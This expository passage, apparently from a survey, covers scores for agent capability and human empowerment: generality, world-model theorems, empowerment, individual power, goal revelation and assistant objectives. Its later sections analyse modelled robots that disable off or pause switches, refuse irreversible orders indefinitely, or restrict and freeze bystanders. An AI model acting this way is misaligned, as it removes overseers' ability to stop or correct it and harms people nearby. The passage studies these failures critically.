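A single total also doesn't show how an agent's successes are distributed. Suppose a test has ten levels of difficulty with ten tasks at each level. One agent solves every task in the first five levels and none above. Another solves five tasks at every level. Both solve 50 out of 100, but the first is dependable up to the fifth level, while the second is a specialist that fails half of the easiest tasks.

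José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues measure capability and generality separately. They plot an agent's success rate against task difficulty and define capability as the area under the curve. Generality depends on how steeply the curve falls. It is highest if the agent solves every task up to one level of difficulty and none beyond it, and lower if its failures are spread across many levels. Two agents can therefore have the same capability but differ in generality. A young child, for example, can be more general than Deep Blue but less capable at the hardest tasks.

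Scoring an agent's skill rather than its situation requires a scale of difficulty that doesn't depend on the agent. An environment's complexity is not a suitable scale, because a complex environment can be easy. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that always gives the maximum reward, so even an agent that does nothing succeeds. They instead call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. With such a scale, an evaluator can report a problem's difficulty alongside the agent's score, and can tell whether the agent's total came from broad competence or a few specialities.

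### Competence across a class of goals

An agent can also score well on average while failing completely at some tasks. The failure rate δ of Richens and colleagues is stricter, because the agent must have at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance of success for every goal up to some depth *n*. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence, or the length of the longest sequence if the goal allows several.

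This standard corrects for a difficult situation, but not for luck. If someone who wants *w* presses buttons at random, her failure rate is 0.5 at A and B, 0.64 at D and 0 at C, where she can't fail.

Richens and colleagues prove that an agent with this kind of competence must have learned how its world works. Suppose a vending machine delivers a drink on 70% of attempts, and an observer who doesn't know this can give the agent any goal. The observer asks the agent either to press a red button and then get at most *k* drinks from 100 attempts, or to press a blue button and then get more than *k*. A competent agent presses blue if *k* is 40, because the machine will almost certainly deliver more than 40 drinks, and red if *k* is 90. As the observer tries different values of *k*, the best agent switches from blue to red at *k* = 70, so its choices reveal the machine's reliability even if the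 observer never sees a drink.

The same method works for the probability *P* that any given action leads from one state to another. The error in the estimate is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) ÷ ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For the vending machine and an agent with a failure rate of 0.25, the error is at most 0.075 if the agent is competent to depth 101, and at most 0.024 if it is competent to depth 1,001. So an agent that often fails must still have an accurate model of its world if it can handle long enough goals.

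The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole state and doesn't choose at random. It also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes worlds with irreversible mistakes. The goals must also involve more than one step, because someone at D who wants *w* would press the same button whether it worked 70% or 40% of the time, as long as the others were worse. Richens and colleagues show that even perfect success at one-step goals places no useful limit on the probabilities.

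They also tested agents that fell short of the standard. In a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. But the agents were consistently competent on average, which was enough for the method to recover the probabilities with a small average error. That error shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions, so the theorem also covers agents that choose at random or see only part of the state. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons is always at least half as likely to succeed as the best agent, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes also shows that competence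 at choosing between just two sequences is enough.

In the theorem, "world model" means only an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that an agent's behaviour contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people use the term for many things, including video generators and learned simulators.

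The standard is hard to apply outside small worlds, because the evaluator must know the best possible chance of success. If a robot succeeds 60% of the time and the best known robot succeeds 80% of the time, the first robot's failure rate appears to be 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. If a perfect robot could succeed 90% of the time, the true failure rate is 1 − 60/90 = 0.33. Comparing an agent with the best known rival therefore gives only a lower limit on its failure rate.

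### Skill that an agent doesn't use

A failure rate also doesn't show whether an agent lacked the ability or didn't use it. The maintenance robot succeeds in 60% of cases, while a perfect one would succeed in 80%. Suppose the maintenance robot could reach 72% by making full use of its abilities. Then 8 of the 20 percentage points it falls short are due to limited skill, and the other 12 are due to a lack of goal-directedness, since it achieves only five sixths of what its abilities allow.

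The middle figure is the difficult one to measure. In their 2025 block-building tests, Everitt and colleagues estimated it by testing the parts of a task separately. For example, they used a language model's accuracy in judging a single block's height to work out how tall a tower it could have built. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that encouraged it to try harder made only a moderate difference. The models they tested are now old, so newer ones may score differently.

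Universal intelligence doesn't distinguish between an agent's ability and its willingness to use that ability. Legg and Hutter concede that an agent might be intelligent without wanting to use its intelligence, but they argue that this would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. Yet it was observable in the block-building tests, where the models showed the ability in one task and neglected it in another. It also matters in practice if the agent might later receive a goal that it does pursue.

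Everitt and colleagues gave the models a known goal. When the goal is unknown, an observer can ask whether assuming one helps to predict what the agent does. Yudkowsky suggests that the improvement in prediction should outweigh the added complexity of assuming a mind with particular wishes. Saying that a coin that always lands heads wants to land heads adds nothing, since "it always lands heads" lets us predict just as much. Assuming a goal does help with a taxi driver. A passenger who doesn't know the city can't predict the turns, but can predict that the taxi will arrive at the airport, even if a closed road forces a detour.

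## Testing the scores in small simulated environments

Researchers can test a capacity score in a simulated world small enough for them to calculate every probability. They decide in advance what result a good score should give, then check which scores give it. Wilson and colleagues note that researchers know the true effects of each action in small simulated worlds, but usually not in large, complex ones. In a large world, a strange result may come from a poor estimate rather than a flaw in the score.

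Exact values can also show which estimation methods are inaccurate. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) compares several estimates with the true values in a gridworld and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. In one method, a language model scored each state using the definition of empowerment and a record of an agent's moves. Its scores were too high because it tended to count variety in the outcomes as influence over them.

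Evaluators should set the requirements before they see the results, because afterwards they can find reasons to favor whichever measure did best. Oberman states his four conditions before he compares POWER and empowerment with his own approach, but he also designed his own measures to meet them. One simple requirement is that the score be 0 wherever the agent's actions make no difference. This alone rules out POWER, which fails it at station C.

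### The four stations compared

The table lists the main scores for the four stations, assuming that the goals are the single outcomes and that the person always finds the best button. In the last column, ">" means "ranks above".

| Score | A | B | C | D | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of buttons | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | C = D > A = B |
| Number of sure outcomes | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | A > C > B = D |
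| POWER, uniform rewards | 0.667 | 0.617 | 0.5 | 0.68 | D > A > B > C |
| Average chance of success | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | D > A = B > C |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.64 | A = B > D > C |
| Individual power, exponent 1 (bits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.49 | D > A = B > C |
| Individual power, exponent 2 (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 | A > D > B = C |
| Individual power, exponent 3 (bits) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.46 | A > D > C > B |

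Heitzig and Potham described the 2025 version of individual power as the effective number of goals a person can achieve. With an exponent of 1, D's 1.49 bits correspond to 2.8 goals and A's 1 bit to 2.

The scores disagree about every pair of stations, but two of the axioms for individual power explain most of the disagreements. Monotonicity requires D to rank above B and A to rank above C, whatever the exponent, because the first station in each pair is better for at least one goal and worse for none. Empowerment violates monotonicity by ranking B above D, and the count of buttons violates it by ranking C above A.

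The other four pairs depend on reliability preference, which requires an exponent above 1. Any such exponent puts A above B. The remaining three pairs depend on how large the exponent is:

- A overtakes D at an exponent of about 1.94.
- C overtakes B at an exponent of 2.
- C overtakes D at an exponent of about 3.89.

The axioms don't determine the exponent, so they don't settle these three comparisons. POWER doesn't directly follow either axiom, because it depends on the distribution of rewards and counts second-best outcomes.

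### What an outcome reveals about a goal

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected empowerment with individual power through a third quantity, goal revelation. It is the number of bits that an observer learns about a person's goal by watching what happens:

Rev = H(*G*) − H(*G* | ξ),

where *G* is the person's goal and ξ (xi) is the course of events. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the goal at the start, and the second is the average uncertainty that remains at the end. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues usually assume that the observer considers all *N* goals equally likely at first. The first term is then log<sub>2</sub> *N*, and revelation cannot exceed it.

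Suppose a friend knows how the buttons at station B work and sees the outcome *w*. He can infer that the person pressed the first button, so she wanted either *w* or *x*. His uncertainty about what she wanted has fallen from 2 bits to 1, so he learns 1 bit from the outcome. At C he learns nothing, because the outcome is always *w*. At D she gets the outcome she wanted 70% of the time, and he learns 0.64 bits.

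Revelation depends on how a person would act under each possible goal, so nobody can measure it from a single visit. If she would act the same way whatever her goal, her revelation is 0.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the remaining uncertainty into two parts. Aliasing arises when different goals lead to the same behaviour. Someone at B presses the same button for *w* and *x*, so 1 bit of uncertainty would remain even for an observer who saw which button she pressed. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching what happens can reveal at most 1 bit about the goal, however well the person pursues it. Ambiguity arises when different behaviours can lead to the same outcome. At D, she has a different button for each goal, but the buttons are unreliable, so all of the remaining 1.36 bits come from ambiguity.

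### A chain from success to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that four quantities always come in the same order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information generated by the person's behaviour ≤ empowerment.

To prove the first inequality, suppose an observer always guesses that the person wanted whichever goal came true. He is right whenever she succeeds, which at D is 70% of the time. He may still be uncertain whether his guess is right and, if it is wrong, which of the other three goals she had. At D, the first uncertainty is 0.88 bits. The second is at most log<sub>2</sub> 3 bits in the 30% of cases where he is wrong, or 0.48 bits on average. The outcome must therefore have removed at least 2 − 0.88 − 0.48 = 0.64 bits of his original 2 bits of uncertainty.

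This reasoning is known as Fano's inequality, and in general it gives

floor = log<sub>2</sub> *N* − *h*(*e*) − *e* log<sub>2</sub>(*N* − 1),

where *e* is the observer's error rate and *h*(*e*) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *e*. Individual power supplies an upper limit on the error rate, 1 − 2<sup>I</sup>/*N*. If this limit is no better than the error rate of random guessing, the floor is 0. The argument requires goals that exclude each other, since the observer otherwise wouldn't know which one to guess. It also requires that none of them has come true before the person acts.

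With an exponent of 1 and no discounting, 2<sup>I</sup>/*N* is the average chance of success. A higher exponent or a discount lowers this number and weakens the floor. With an exponent of 2, for example, B's floor drops from 0.21 bits to 0. Reliability preference therefore adds nothing to the guarantee, which comes from the plain chances of success.

The second inequality holds because a goal can affect the world only through the person's actions, so events cannot reveal more about the goal than the actions pass on. The usual proof for communication lines assumes that, once we know a person's actions, her goal and the outcome are no longer related. That assumption can fail here because people react to what they see. Suppose someone wants a coin to land on a particular side, has no influence on the toss, and cheers if she gets her wish. The result alone reveals nothing about her wish, but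 it reveals the wish completely once we know whether she cheered. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use directed information, which counts only the effect of actions on later states and so excludes the cheer, which came after the toss.

The third inequality holds because empowerment is the largest amount of information that any behaviour could generate, so the person's actual behaviour cannot generate more.

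The table applies the chain to the stations, with an exponent of 1. All values are in bits.

| Station | Floor | Goal revelation | Information from behaviour | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1 |
| B | 0.21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

At D all four quantities are equal. At A, the middle two depend on what a person does when she can't achieve her goal. The table assumes that someone who wants *y* or *z* presses the button for *w*. If she instead pressed either button at random, her behaviour would generate 1 bit, but the outcome would reveal only 0.5 bits about her goal. The other 0.5 bits would come from her random choices, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence. It is zero when people never choose at random.

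The floor must lie below empowerment. Where the inequality that Heitzig and Potham proved applies, individual power is at least as large as empowerment, so empowerment lies between the two.

A higher floor doesn't imply higher revelation either. D's floor is higher than B's (0.64 bits against 0.21), but its revelation is lower. Raising the floor rules out low values of revelation, and revelation reaches its maximum when every goal is certain. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore reject the claim that maximising individual power also maximises revelation.

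### Two worlds that separate the scores

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also built two small worlds in which a quantity higher up the chain is large while one below it is 0. The table gives their results, with the average chance of success in the last row.

| Score | Switchboard works | Doors work | Buttons as labelled | Buttons swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 9 | 3.70 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
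| Goal revelation (bits) | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Floor from individual power (bits) | 0 | 2 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Average chance of success | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

In the first world, a person stands in a hallway with doors to four rooms, and her goal is to enter a particular one. The hallway also has a board of seven switches that don't affect the rooms. She has three steps, and at each step she can try a door, flip a switch or wait. A robot follows one of two policies, which let either only the switches or only the doors work.

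With the switchboard working, she can flip one of the seven switches or none, so she has eight options at each step. Three steps allow 8<sup>3</sup> = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits. With the doors working, she can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hallway throughout, which makes 13 courses of events, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is 5.30 bits higher with the switchboard working, even though she cannot reach any goal then. Revelation is 0 in that case because a person who wants a room keeps trying its door, and nothing happens whichever door it is.

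The difference grows without limit as the board gains switches or the person gains time. Even two switches give 27 possible courses of events in three steps, or 4.75 bits. The difference remains when we measure only influence on the final state. Three steps can leave the seven switches in 64 different arrangements, which is 6 bits, while the doors allow only five final positions, or 2.32 bits.

However, individual power avoids this mistake only because somebody listed the four rooms as the goals. If every final state counted as a goal, individual power would also be 6 bits with the switchboard and 2.32 with the doors. POWER would have the same problem if each final state had its own random reward: it would be 0.98 with the switchboard and 0.83 with the doors. The example is a strong objection to empowerment if the evaluator knows that nobody cares about the switches. If the switches controlled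 the heating in seven flats, a preference for the switchboard could be reasonable.

The second world has two goals and a button for each. A button works 90% of the time, and otherwise nothing happens. A successful press reveals the full bit about which goal the person had, and a failure reveals nothing, so revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone swaps the wires so that each button produces what the other should, an observer who knows about the swap learns just as much from the outcome as before, but the person's chance of success drops from 90% to 0. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that no measure that stays the same when the goals are swapped can guarantee any success, and this includes any number calculated from revelation alone.

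The result depends on the person pressing the same button as before. If she learns about the swap, she can press the other button and succeed 90% of the time again. The swap therefore changes neither individual power for a fully informed person nor POWER. Swapped labels would be a brief nuisance on a lift that someone uses every day, but they would matter a great deal on a fire alarm that she uses once in her life. A score can reflect this difference only if it includes a model of what people know.

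Designers of control devices had already faced a version of the problem. In *First Contact*, Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) wanted to train an interface, such as the controls of an artificial limb, without knowing what its user was trying to do. They observed that scrambling the keys of a keyboard doesn't change how much information a keypress carries about the character that appears. To address this, they added a second quantity, the information that the current situation carries about the user's next command. They assumed that people give more erratic commands when a device confuses them, which lowers this quantity.

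Their combined score did reasonably well on 540,000 recorded examples of people typing, controlling simulated robots and playing video games with keyboards or eye movements. Its average rank correlation with actual success was 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In each of the five areas studied, people did best with the interface that scored highest.

So an information score can track success when people react to a bad interface by acting erratically. It would still miss the swapped buttons if the person confidently pressed the wrong one every time. Reddy and colleagues' assumption is most plausible for devices that people use continuously, because they soon notice that something is wrong.

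### Fifty thousand random situations

Designed environments can show that two scores diverge, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chooses one of eight actions, which leads to one of five outcomes, and each outcome is a goal. They drew each action's outcome probabilities at random, with every possible set equally likely. The person always takes the action with the best chance of achieving her goal. The researchers calculated individual power with an exponent of 1 and no discounting.

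The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274, so the floor guaranteed a little over half of revelation. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, which corresponds to a success rate of about 47%, compared with 20% by luck.

The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of the uncertainty that remained, 1.687 bits came from ambiguity, where unreliable actions obscured people's goals. Only 0.138 bits came from aliasing, where different goals had the same best action, even though this occurred in about a third of the states.

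The researchers then ranked the 50 states of each environment by each score and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation. This correlation is the share of pairs of states that two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Scores compared | Average rank correlation | Environments with the same best state |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 57.8% |
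| Goal revelation and floor | 0.62 | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and floor | 0.58 | not given |

The floor always rises with individual power in these worlds, so the two rank the states in the same order. The last row therefore also compares empowerment with individual power, and with the average chance of success. A correlation of 0.58 means that empowerment and these scores put about four in five pairs of states in the same order and the rest in opposite orders.

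Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' comparison to a coin flip understates how well the scores agree on the best state, because two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on it only 2% of the time. Near misses were also common. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked above about 96% of states in revelation, and the state with the highest revelation ranked above about 98% in empowerment. Choosing a state by one of these scores therefore usually gave a good result on the next score up the chain, though often not the best.

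The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the environments grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions. It was higher when most actions had one likely result than when their results were spread out. Real environments have far more than eight outcomes, but the simulations don't show whether the correlation would keep falling at the same rate.

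The design of the sample also makes empowerment and individual power more likely to agree. Every outcome is a goal, so no state gives a person influence over things that don't matter to her, as the switchboard does. She also knows what every action does, unlike in the swapped-buttons case. Adding either irrelevant outcomes or uncertainty about actions could change the results completely. Suppose half the states also had a switch that affected none of the goals, and the person could set it while choosing her action. The switch would add one bit to the empowerment of those states, more than the average of 0.585, without changing individual power. Empowerment would then mostly rank states by whether they had a switch.

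The simulation doesn't test reliability preference either, because the exponent was 1. At the four stations, raising the exponent to 2 changed the order.

### What a single choice leaves out

The chain holds for any fixed number of steps, but the random environments last only one step. A person in them can't make an irreversible mistake, take a detour or wait for a better moment. She can't respond to what happens after her first action either, so the part of the proof that deals with such responses isn't needed for the simulation. The gridworld experiments with POWER used a longer horizon, but they assumed perfect play and tested a different score. Heitzig and Potham conjecture that a similar form of the relation they proved between individual power and empowerment holds over many steps with a suitable list of goals.

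Everyone in these worlds also sees the complete state, unlike the agent in the maze with the cheese. Wilson and colleagues distinguish objective empowerment, calculated from the true effects of actions, from subjective empowerment, calculated from what the agent believes about them. Someone who wrongly believes a door is locked has more objective than subjective empowerment, and she may never try the handle. Wilson and colleagues say that one would ideally measure what the agent can actually do, rather than either of these. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that hidden information would change both the formula for a person's chances and the argument about the observer who guesses her goal.

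Their worlds also contain only one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a second. The researchers generated five-by-five grids containing walls, movable boxes, a user, a bystander and an assistant. The assistant learned to increase the user's influence over the state three steps ahead, measured by how the user actually behaved instead of by the theoretical maximum. The researchers then compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

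The bystander lost influence in 27% to 56% of the layouts, depending on what the assistant was able to do. In some of them, the bystander started trapped in a corner by a box, and the assistant never moved the box because that wouldn't have helped the user. An assistant that inferred the user's goal and helped with it reduced the bystander's influence in 49% to 96% of layouts. These figures count how many layouts had a loss, not how large the losses were. A test with one person can therefore miss another person's loss of influence, even if it measures the first person's influence perfectly.

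### A floor from interaction logs

Outside small worlds, an evaluator rarely knows what would happen if a person pursued each possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a second floor for goal revelation that needs only the two rates they suggest comparing in a system's records. If *P* is the users' success rate and *q* is the rate that luck alone would produce, then

revelation ≥ *P* log<sub>2</sub>(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log<sub>2</sub>((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*)).

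The assistant has a success rate of 60% and its sessions satisfy 3 of 20 goals on average, so the floor is 0.77 bits. The floor would drop to 0.26 bits at a success rate of 40%, and to 0 at 15%, because people would then do no better than chance.

The proof compares the real records with a shuffled version, in which each session has a goal drawn at random from the list. Revelation measures how much the two sets of records differ. The evaluator keeps only one fact about each session, whether it satisfied the goal attached to it. Discarding the other details can't create differences between the two sets, so the difference in this one fact can't be larger than the revelation.

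This floor allows goals to overlap, unlike the floor from individual power. It is 0 for the passenger locked in the train, who always succeeds by luck alone, but individual power gives her 3 bits.

The floor can be positive even when people aren't getting what they want. If the assistant's success rate dropped to 0 while its sessions still satisfied three other goals on average, the floor would be 0.23 bits, because the outcome would reveal what a person's goal was not, much as with the swapped buttons. The evaluator therefore has to check that the success rate is above the rate expected from luck. Those two rates are also easier to understand than the floor. The floor is useful mainly because, through the chain, it sets a lower limit on empowerment without requiring a model of the world.

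The formula assumes that people pursue all the goals on the list equally often, which is unlikely in practice. Suppose 90% of an assistant's users want lunch, and it brings lunch whatever they ask for. The success rate is 90%, and each session satisfies one goal out of 20, so the formula gives 3.4 bits. But the outcome is always the same, so it gives no information about what the user wanted. The evaluator can correct this by pairing each session's outcome with the goal of another session chosen at random, and using the success rate of these mismatched pairs as *q*. Here *q* is also 90%, so the floor is 0.

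The rates are easy to estimate if there are accurate records of what each user wanted and which goals each session satisfied. With 10,000 independent sessions, a measured success rate of 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor only to monitor a system, not to train it, because rewarding a system for a measurement gives it an incentive to distort that measurement.

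Logs also leave out the goals people have given up on. If a travel service stops booking trains and its customers stop asking for them, the service's success rate may recover even though customers can do less than before. An evaluator could detect this by recruiting volunteers and giving each a goal drawn at random from the original list, which would also make all the goals equally common.

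## What a system does when told to raise the score

An evaluator testing a score chooses which situations to score, but a system maximising it searches for the highest-scoring situation it can bring about, which may be one the evaluator never considered. In the hallway with four doors and a board of irrelevant switches, empowerment was used only as a measure, and it ranked the wrong arrangement first. A robot told to maximise the person's empowerment would keep the doors shut so that the switches work.

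### Why maximise a person's capacity at all?

The usual alternative is an assistant that does what its user wants now. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that such an assistant is unsafe even if it is truthful and understands its user perfectly. What people want depends partly on their surroundings, so an assistant that acts on their wishes can also change them, and simple, predictable wishes are easier to satisfy. People may not notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

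Their simulations show how this could happen. A simulated person chooses repeatedly among four options with the same average reward. In one version, the value she places on each option drifts at random, and she still chooses all four about equally often after 10,000 choices. In another, a recommender suggests the option it thinks she values most, and each suggestion nudges her values slightly. The nudge is 1/200 the size of the random changes, yet one option comes to dominate. Using a recommender that knows only her original values weakens this effect but does not prevent it.

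Such a small nudge can matter because random changes mostly cancel. If each random change moves a value up or down by 1, 10,000 of them typically leave it about 100 from where it started, while 10,000 nudges of 1/200 in the same direction move it by 50. In the simulation, recommending an option makes it more valuable to the person by assumption, so the results are not evidence of how strongly real people react.

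Mitelut and colleagues propose giving AI systems a separate objective, alongside their tasks, of preserving people's agency. Their formula adds up the value of the goals still open to people and penalises a loss in any one of them, so that a large gain elsewhere does not easily justify it. Instead of this formula, they simulated a hard limit on how far the recommender could shift the person's values. The limit kept the other options in use, a result they call trivial because the limit directly forbids the harm.

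### Combining power across people and time

Heitzig and Potham go further and make people's power the robot's only objective. Their axioms for combining several people's power resemble those for individual power, and lead to

P = −log<sub>2</sub> Σ<sub>*h*</sub> 2<sup>−κI(*h*)</sup>,

where *h* runs over the people and I(*h*) is each person's individual power in bits. The number κ (kappa) is positive and sets how strongly the score favours people with little power. With κ = 1, someone with 1 bit, which is a free choice between two things, adds 1/2 to the sum. Someone with 0 bits adds 1, and someone with 10 bits adds less than 0.001. A smaller sum means a higher score.

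This rule protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each, the sum is 1. If the robot takes away one person's only choice, that person alone adds 1 to the sum, so the total stays above 1 however much power the other person gains. People with more options have less protection. Heitzig and Potham calculate that if someone with many options loses one, giving two more to an equally powerful person makes up for the loss, as does giving five more to someone with twice as many options.

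The protection also weakens when several people gain. With three people at 1 bit each, the sum is 1.5. Taking away one person's last choice then raises the score if the other two end up with more than 2 bits each. To rule this out when *n* others gain, κ must be at least log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + 1), which is about 10 for a thousand people and 33 for eight billion. With such a large κ, the score depends almost entirely on the people with the least power.

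The formula has a more basic problem with the number of people. Every person adds to a sum that lowers the score, so a world with fewer people scores higher if everyone else's power stays the same. A robot could raise the score by preventing births, or by letting people die, unless the designer keeps counting the dead as people with 0 bits of power. Heitzig and Potham expect problems about population and who counts as human to arise in very large settings, but this one already appears with two people.

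To combine power over time, the robot takes the sum over people at each future moment and raises it to an exponent η (eta). It then adds up the results, with less weight on later moments, and tries to keep the total small. When the future is uncertain, another exponent sets how strongly the robot avoids risk. With η above 1, the robot prefers that two people take turns having 1 and 2 bits of power rather than both have 1 bit today and 2 bits tomorrow.

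A person's last choice is less protected when taking it away gives her more choices later. Suppose κ and η are both 1 and there is no discounting. A day with 0 bits instead of 1 adds 0.5 to the total, and each later day with 2 bits instead of 1 subtracts 0.25. Three better days therefore outweigh a day without choice, so the robot could lock someone in for a day to give her more options for the rest of the week.

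### Menus and confirmations

A robot that maximises individual power would limit how many buttons it gives a person to choose from, because extra buttons can reduce her power through mistakes by more than they increase it through choice. Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot would offer about the number that gives her the most power, which is 19 for someone with a rationality β of 3 and an exponent of 2. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many buttons as possible.

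If the robot underestimates the person, it withholds options she could have used. Someone with β = 5 would do best with about 147 buttons, so a robot that estimates her β at 3 would hide most of them. Grouping options can also sometimes prevent mistakes better than hiding them. Suppose the robot sorts 100 options into ten submenus of ten, and a person with β = 3 knows what each submenu contains. In the same model of behaviour, without discounting, her power is 3.39 bits, compared with 1.51 for a single list of 100 and 2.40 for a list of 19.

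The robot would also sometimes ask for confirmation. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time it asks. The robot acts once she has given the same answer *k* times in a row, and starts again if her answers differ. With a discount factor γ per answer, her capability for the task she wants is

γ<sup>*k*</sup>*p* ÷ (1 − γ<sup>*k*</sup>*q*),

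where *p* = (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that all *k* answers are right and *q* = 1 − *p* − ε<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance that they differ. The table gives her capability for γ = 0.99.

| Error rate | Order only | Order and one confirmation | Order and two confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.985 | 0.980 | 0.970 |
| 10% | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| 30% | 0.693 | 0.816 | 0.856 |
| 50% | 0.495 | 0.480 | 0.445 |

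At an error rate of 10%, the best rule is to ask twice, once for the order and once for confirmation. The 2025 version of the model didn't include the delay in the first round of questions, so the best rule came out as one with a second confirmation. Confirmation wastes time if errors are very rare and is useless if the person answers at random. Mistakes in the model are independent, which is realistic for slips of the finger but not for misunderstandings, because a person who has misunderstood what task A is will confirm her mistake every time.

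This robot has committed to obeying after *k* matching answers, and it values only the power the person has when it starts asking. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that also values her later power to ask more often, because an irreversible task ends her choice and another question postpones that. They argue that it will still obey eventually, because otherwise she could never reach her goal.

That argument works for a robot that commits itself beforehand, but not for one that decides again at each step by looking only at the states that follow. Suppose the task can't be undone and leaves her nothing else to choose, and the world lasts equally long whether the robot obeys now or waits. Obeying then leaves her with 0 bits, and waiting can't leave her with less, so the robot never has a reason to obey now.

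### Commitments and off switches

Heitzig and Potham also predict that the robot will make binding commitments about how it will respond to people's actions, because people can achieve more when they know what the robot will do. Their proof covers one perfectly rational person and a robot that can communicate its whole plan.

A robot with only a few buttons to label would have to choose which plans to offer. Heitzig and Potham suggest sorting the person's possible goals into as many groups as there are buttons. The robot finds the best plan for each group, moves each goal to the group whose plan serves it best, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. A household robot with three buttons might end up with one plan for cleaning, one for cooking and one for repairs.

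To find out whether people could stop such a robot, Heitzig and Potham let it decide whether its pause button and its destroy button work. The person has more power while the robot is helping her, and each working button gives her another choice. They find that the robot usually leaves the pause button on and turns the destroy button off, because a pause interrupts its help only temporarily. In their example, her power is 100 with the robot's help and 90 without it. The robot leaves the pause button on if she would pause it less than about one eleventh of the time.

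The 2026 paper gives these two figures in bits, but its calculation treats them as numbers of goals, as the 2025 version did. The difference affects the conclusion. If each button adds a full bit, and κ and η are both 1, then the formula for long-term power implies that the robot prefers a working pause button to none only if

*p* < 1 ÷ (γ(*r* − 1)),

where *p* is the probability that she pauses it at any step, γ is the robot's discount factor and *r* is the factor by which its help multiplies the number of goals she can attain. With γ = 0.99, a robot that doubles her goals always leaves the button on. One that multiplies them by 11 turns it off if she would pause it more than about 10% of the time. One that multiplies them by 1,024, which adds 10 bits, turns it off at about 0.1%. The more useful the robot is, the less pausing it tolerates.

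This is a weak form of corrigibility, an AI system's tendency to let people correct or stop it. People most need an off switch when the robot is wrong about how helpful it is. In this model, a robot that overestimates its usefulness is more likely to disable the switch.

### A key and a door

In 2025, Heitzig and Potham tested their objective in a small gridworld. A simulated person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door that she could not open. The robot did not know which square she wanted, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how she would behave for each goal, then learned by trial and error which of its own actions increased her power. The reliability exponent was 2, κ was 1, η was 1.1 and both discount factors were 0.99.

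Heitzig and Potham trained the robot five times from different random starting points. In all five runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, though nobody had rewarded it for any of these steps.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful sequence of actions from a capacity score alone. It provides little evidence about whether individual power is a better target than the other scores, because opening a door increases nearly all of them. If the door doubles the number of cells a person can reliably reach, for example, her long-run empowerment also rises by 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham report no comparison with another objective. The world also contained only one person, and the robot had no opportunity to deceive her, restrict her or disable an off switch.

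### Helping one person at another's expense

In a set of small grids called Disempower-Grid, Yang and colleagues found that helping a user can reduce a bystander's influence. The harm depends on the assistant's abilities and objective. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random. Each figure comes from 100 layouts and has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points.

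| What the assistant can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The researchers watched some of the worst cases. An assistant that could only push boxes sometimes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there. One that could also pull them built a narrow passage and stood in it. Assistants that pursued the user's goal often froze the bystander, which Yang and colleagues think removed an unpredictable obstacle from the user's path. Assistants that pursued the user's empowerment had less reason to do this, because the estimate of empowerment already assumes that the bystander moves at random. The comparison may also have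 favoured them, because a random assistant sometimes freezes the bystander too.

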